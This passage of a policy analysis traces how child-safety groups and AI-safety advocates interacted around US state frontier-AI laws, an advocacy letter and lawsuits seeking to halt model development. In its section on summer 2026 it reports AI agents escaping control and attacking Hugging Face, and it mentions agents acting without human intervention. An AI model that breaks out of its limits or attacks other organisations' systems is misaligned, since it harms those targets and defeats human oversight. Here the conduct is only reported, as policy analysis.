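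Hochul signed a week after the letter. The Tech Oversight Project gave parents much of the credit, though as an organiser it had an interest in doing so. The legislature had voted long before the letter, so the parents could have influenced only the signature and the final negotiations, which weakened the bill. The version they defended set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The signed law caps them at $1 million and $3 million, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). It kept the requirement to report incidents within 72 hours.

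After passing its frontier law, New York turned to child safety. By 5 June 2026 its legislature had approved the strict chatbot bill that Hochul signed in October, and Common Sense Media (2026) said it had worked on the bill for more than a year. Passing the frontier law had not kept New York's legislators from acting on child safety, and they could work on both subjects at once.

Illinois is the best test of whether a frontier bill needs child-safety groups. In February 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed SB 3261, which combined frontier regulation with child safety, as Utah's HB 286 did. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) describes a "public safety and child protection plan", outside audits and whistleblower protection. Large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers would have had to publish a plan, which would have closed the main gap in Utah's bill. Neither chamber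 had passed the Illinois bill by mid-May, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026).

On 13 May lawmakers announced SB 315, a bill from the same sponsor that dealt only with frontier AI. The Senate passed it 52–5 about a week later (Schweikert 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). The House passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. A separate bill on companion chatbots, SB 316, was before a House committee on 27 May, when the trade group NetChoice attacked it for letting people keep suing under product liability law. Laura Ellman, who sponsored SB 316 and had co-sponsored the combined bill, wanted SB 316 to prevent self-harm and sexually explicit conversations with minors, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Ellman advances AI companion safety bill to protect youth and vulnerable users*. After legislators separated the subjects, the frontier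 bill moved faster.

Illinois passed SB 315, the strictest of the three frontier laws, with no visible help from the child-safety movement. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and the Secure AI Project helped to shape it. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, names no child-safety group among the bill's supporters. Some may have helped without being reported, but the companies' support probably mattered more. Legislators also didn't need stories about children to explain the bill. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited an "AI-inspired mass shooting", an attack on a water utility and an Anthropic model that the company had considered too dangerous to release.

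Jonathan Iwry, of the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that the real question was whether such laws lead to stronger ones or whether modest standards "get locked in as the long-term norm". In the second case, weak frontier laws would themselves displace stronger regulation. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three states' laws are nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, and OpenAI endorses them as the basis of a national standard. A legislator in a fourth state can copy the text and decide that nothing more is needed. For AI safety groups, this danger seems at least as serious as the one Leicht described.

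### Tools that moved between the laws

Legislators could still have borrowed tools from one kind of law for the other. The table shows which laws include each of the four procedures that both movements want.

| Procedure | Frontier laws | Children's chatbot laws |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Proposed in Utah's HB 286 and Illinois's SB 3261 |
| Independent audit | SB 315, every year from 2028; cut from SB 53 | Adam's Law, first by 2029; cut from SB 243 and AB 1064 |
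| Incident reports by companies | Within 15 days in SB 53, 72 hours in the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Adam's Law sets up a public complaint system instead |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53, SB 315 | Cut from AB 1064 |

Audits come closest to being a policy tool that moved from frontier regulation to child-safety legislation. They appeared in SB 1047 and then in the first version of AB 1064. By September 2025 they were gone from both AB 1064 and SB 53, even though both movements were active in Sacramento. Two audit requirements became law in 2026, one in Illinois in July and one in Adam's Law in September.

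Adam's Law can't have copied its audits from Illinois, because they come from the ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI agreed on in January. But accepting child-safety audits in January may have made it easier for OpenAI to accept frontier-safety audits in May. Nobody involved seems to have said so, and OpenAI had other reasons to prefer matching state laws.

Child-safety law could offer a model for frontier legislation. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told Dougherty that Illinois's auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company could follow a poor plan and still release something dangerous. Adam's Law lists the harms that a company must take reasonable measures to prevent, which should give auditors a standard the company didn't write. No state has yet adopted this approach in a frontier law.

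None of the enacted children's laws includes incident reporting or whistleblower protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three frontier laws as sharing one regulatory template. Legislators copied that template from state to state and took little from chatbot laws.

Combined bills have generally failed, but Connecticut's SB 5 is an exception. It has rules on both frontier models and companion chatbots for minors, according to IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line*. Its author, Senator James Maroney, called it "a start" and said he would like to do more, whereas the displacement argument assumes that legislators will not want to.

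### The letter of 16 September 2026

Six days after Newsom signed Adam's Law, 20 organisations asked Senate leaders for binding rules on frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter. The signatories wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They wanted:

- safety standards that the government sets and can enforce;
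- mandatory, independent audits and evaluations of advanced models;
- a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further.

Common Sense Media, Design It For Us and the Institute for Family Studies signed alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed as an individual.

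The letter is the clearest convergence so far between child-safety groups and AI safety advocates. In 2025 Common Sense Media had supported a frontier law that required companies to disclose their own plans, but now it was asking the government to write the standards. The Institute for Family Studies belongs to the Alliance for a Better Future, which hadn't discussed frontier risk when it launched in March. The letter mentions chatbot rules for children only near the end, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". Children's safety is Common Sense Media's main subject, so its signature suggests that it still wanted frontier regulation after winning Adam's Law.

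But signing the letter commits a group to very little. It doesn't show whether Common Sense Media will spend money or lobbyists' time on frontier rules, or give up anything for them in a negotiation. Fairplay, ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Heat Initiative didn't sign. Consumer Reports did, though its main concern is neither children nor catastrophe, so by September 2026 a group could be worried without having campaigned on chatbots.

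### The suit to halt development

Two months later, on 12 November, the Heat Initiative went further and joined Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The groups asked a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, Boston 25 News reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The claims rest on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which Attorney General Rob Bonta also used against OpenAI four days later.

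Brooke Istook, the Heat Initiative's chief executive, explained the decision in the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. She said chatbots had pushed children towards suicide, and that if companies built systems they couldn't control, "the protections we've spent years fighting for won't be enough." This links the two causes better than the usual argument from the companies' record, because rules for children's products do little if nobody can control the products.

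Most of the case is not about children. According to Common Dreams, the complaint cites agents that acted without human intervention, staff who resigned in protest, and executives' predictions of disaster. The plaintiffs also say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threat from advancing models. Plaintiffs often make this kind of claim to show that they have the right to sue, so it may be exaggerated. If it is true of the Heat Initiative, though, frontier risk has displaced some child-safety work, which is the reverse of what Leicht feared.

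A single child-safety group's lawsuit doesn't show that the movement wants a halt, and a court may never order one. Florida's case against OpenAI is stronger evidence that child-safety litigation can be used to seek limits on frontier development. The state sued in June, partly over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The motion was still pending in November. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, so the pause can't be credited to Florida.

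### The escapes of summer 2026

In July, between Florida's complaint and its motion, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes. These incidents are the main alternative explanation for the convergence, and a good one. The September letter opens its argument with "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. It only briefly mentions products that endanger their users.

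The escapes also seem to have influenced OpenAI, which had worked to weaken SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The existing duties had not covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had just disclosed such an incident and had an obvious interest in rules that would also bind its rivals, but no chatbot campaign had asked for this change.

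The escapes came too late to explain how the allies first came together. Parents' and children's groups had been supporting frontier bills since 2024, OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audits in May, and California, New York and Illinois had all enacted their frontier laws by 6 July. The escapes are a better explanation of why the allies' demands grew within a few months from published plans to government standards and, in the Heat Initiative's case, a halt.

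More capable models were also attracting attention before July. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* credits new capabilities with renewing attention to risk, and Didech's speech in Illinois is an example. Nobody can measure how much the child-safety campaigns added, because several causes were acting at once and there are only three state laws to compare. The order of events suggests that the campaigns contributed modestly, by supplying some of the people who were ready to sign when the escapes gave them a reason.

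SB 53 shows how little child-safety groups could do for frontier regulation before the Hugging Face attack. In July 2025 the bill would have made developers report any loss of control that caused death, injury or "damage to rights in money or property". Under that wording, a developer might have had to report the attack to California, depending on what Hugging Face lost. By September, Common Sense Media and the parents' groups were listed as supporters, but legislators had narrowed the definition to death or bodily injury. Eleven months later, OpenAI was asking legislators to widen the law again.
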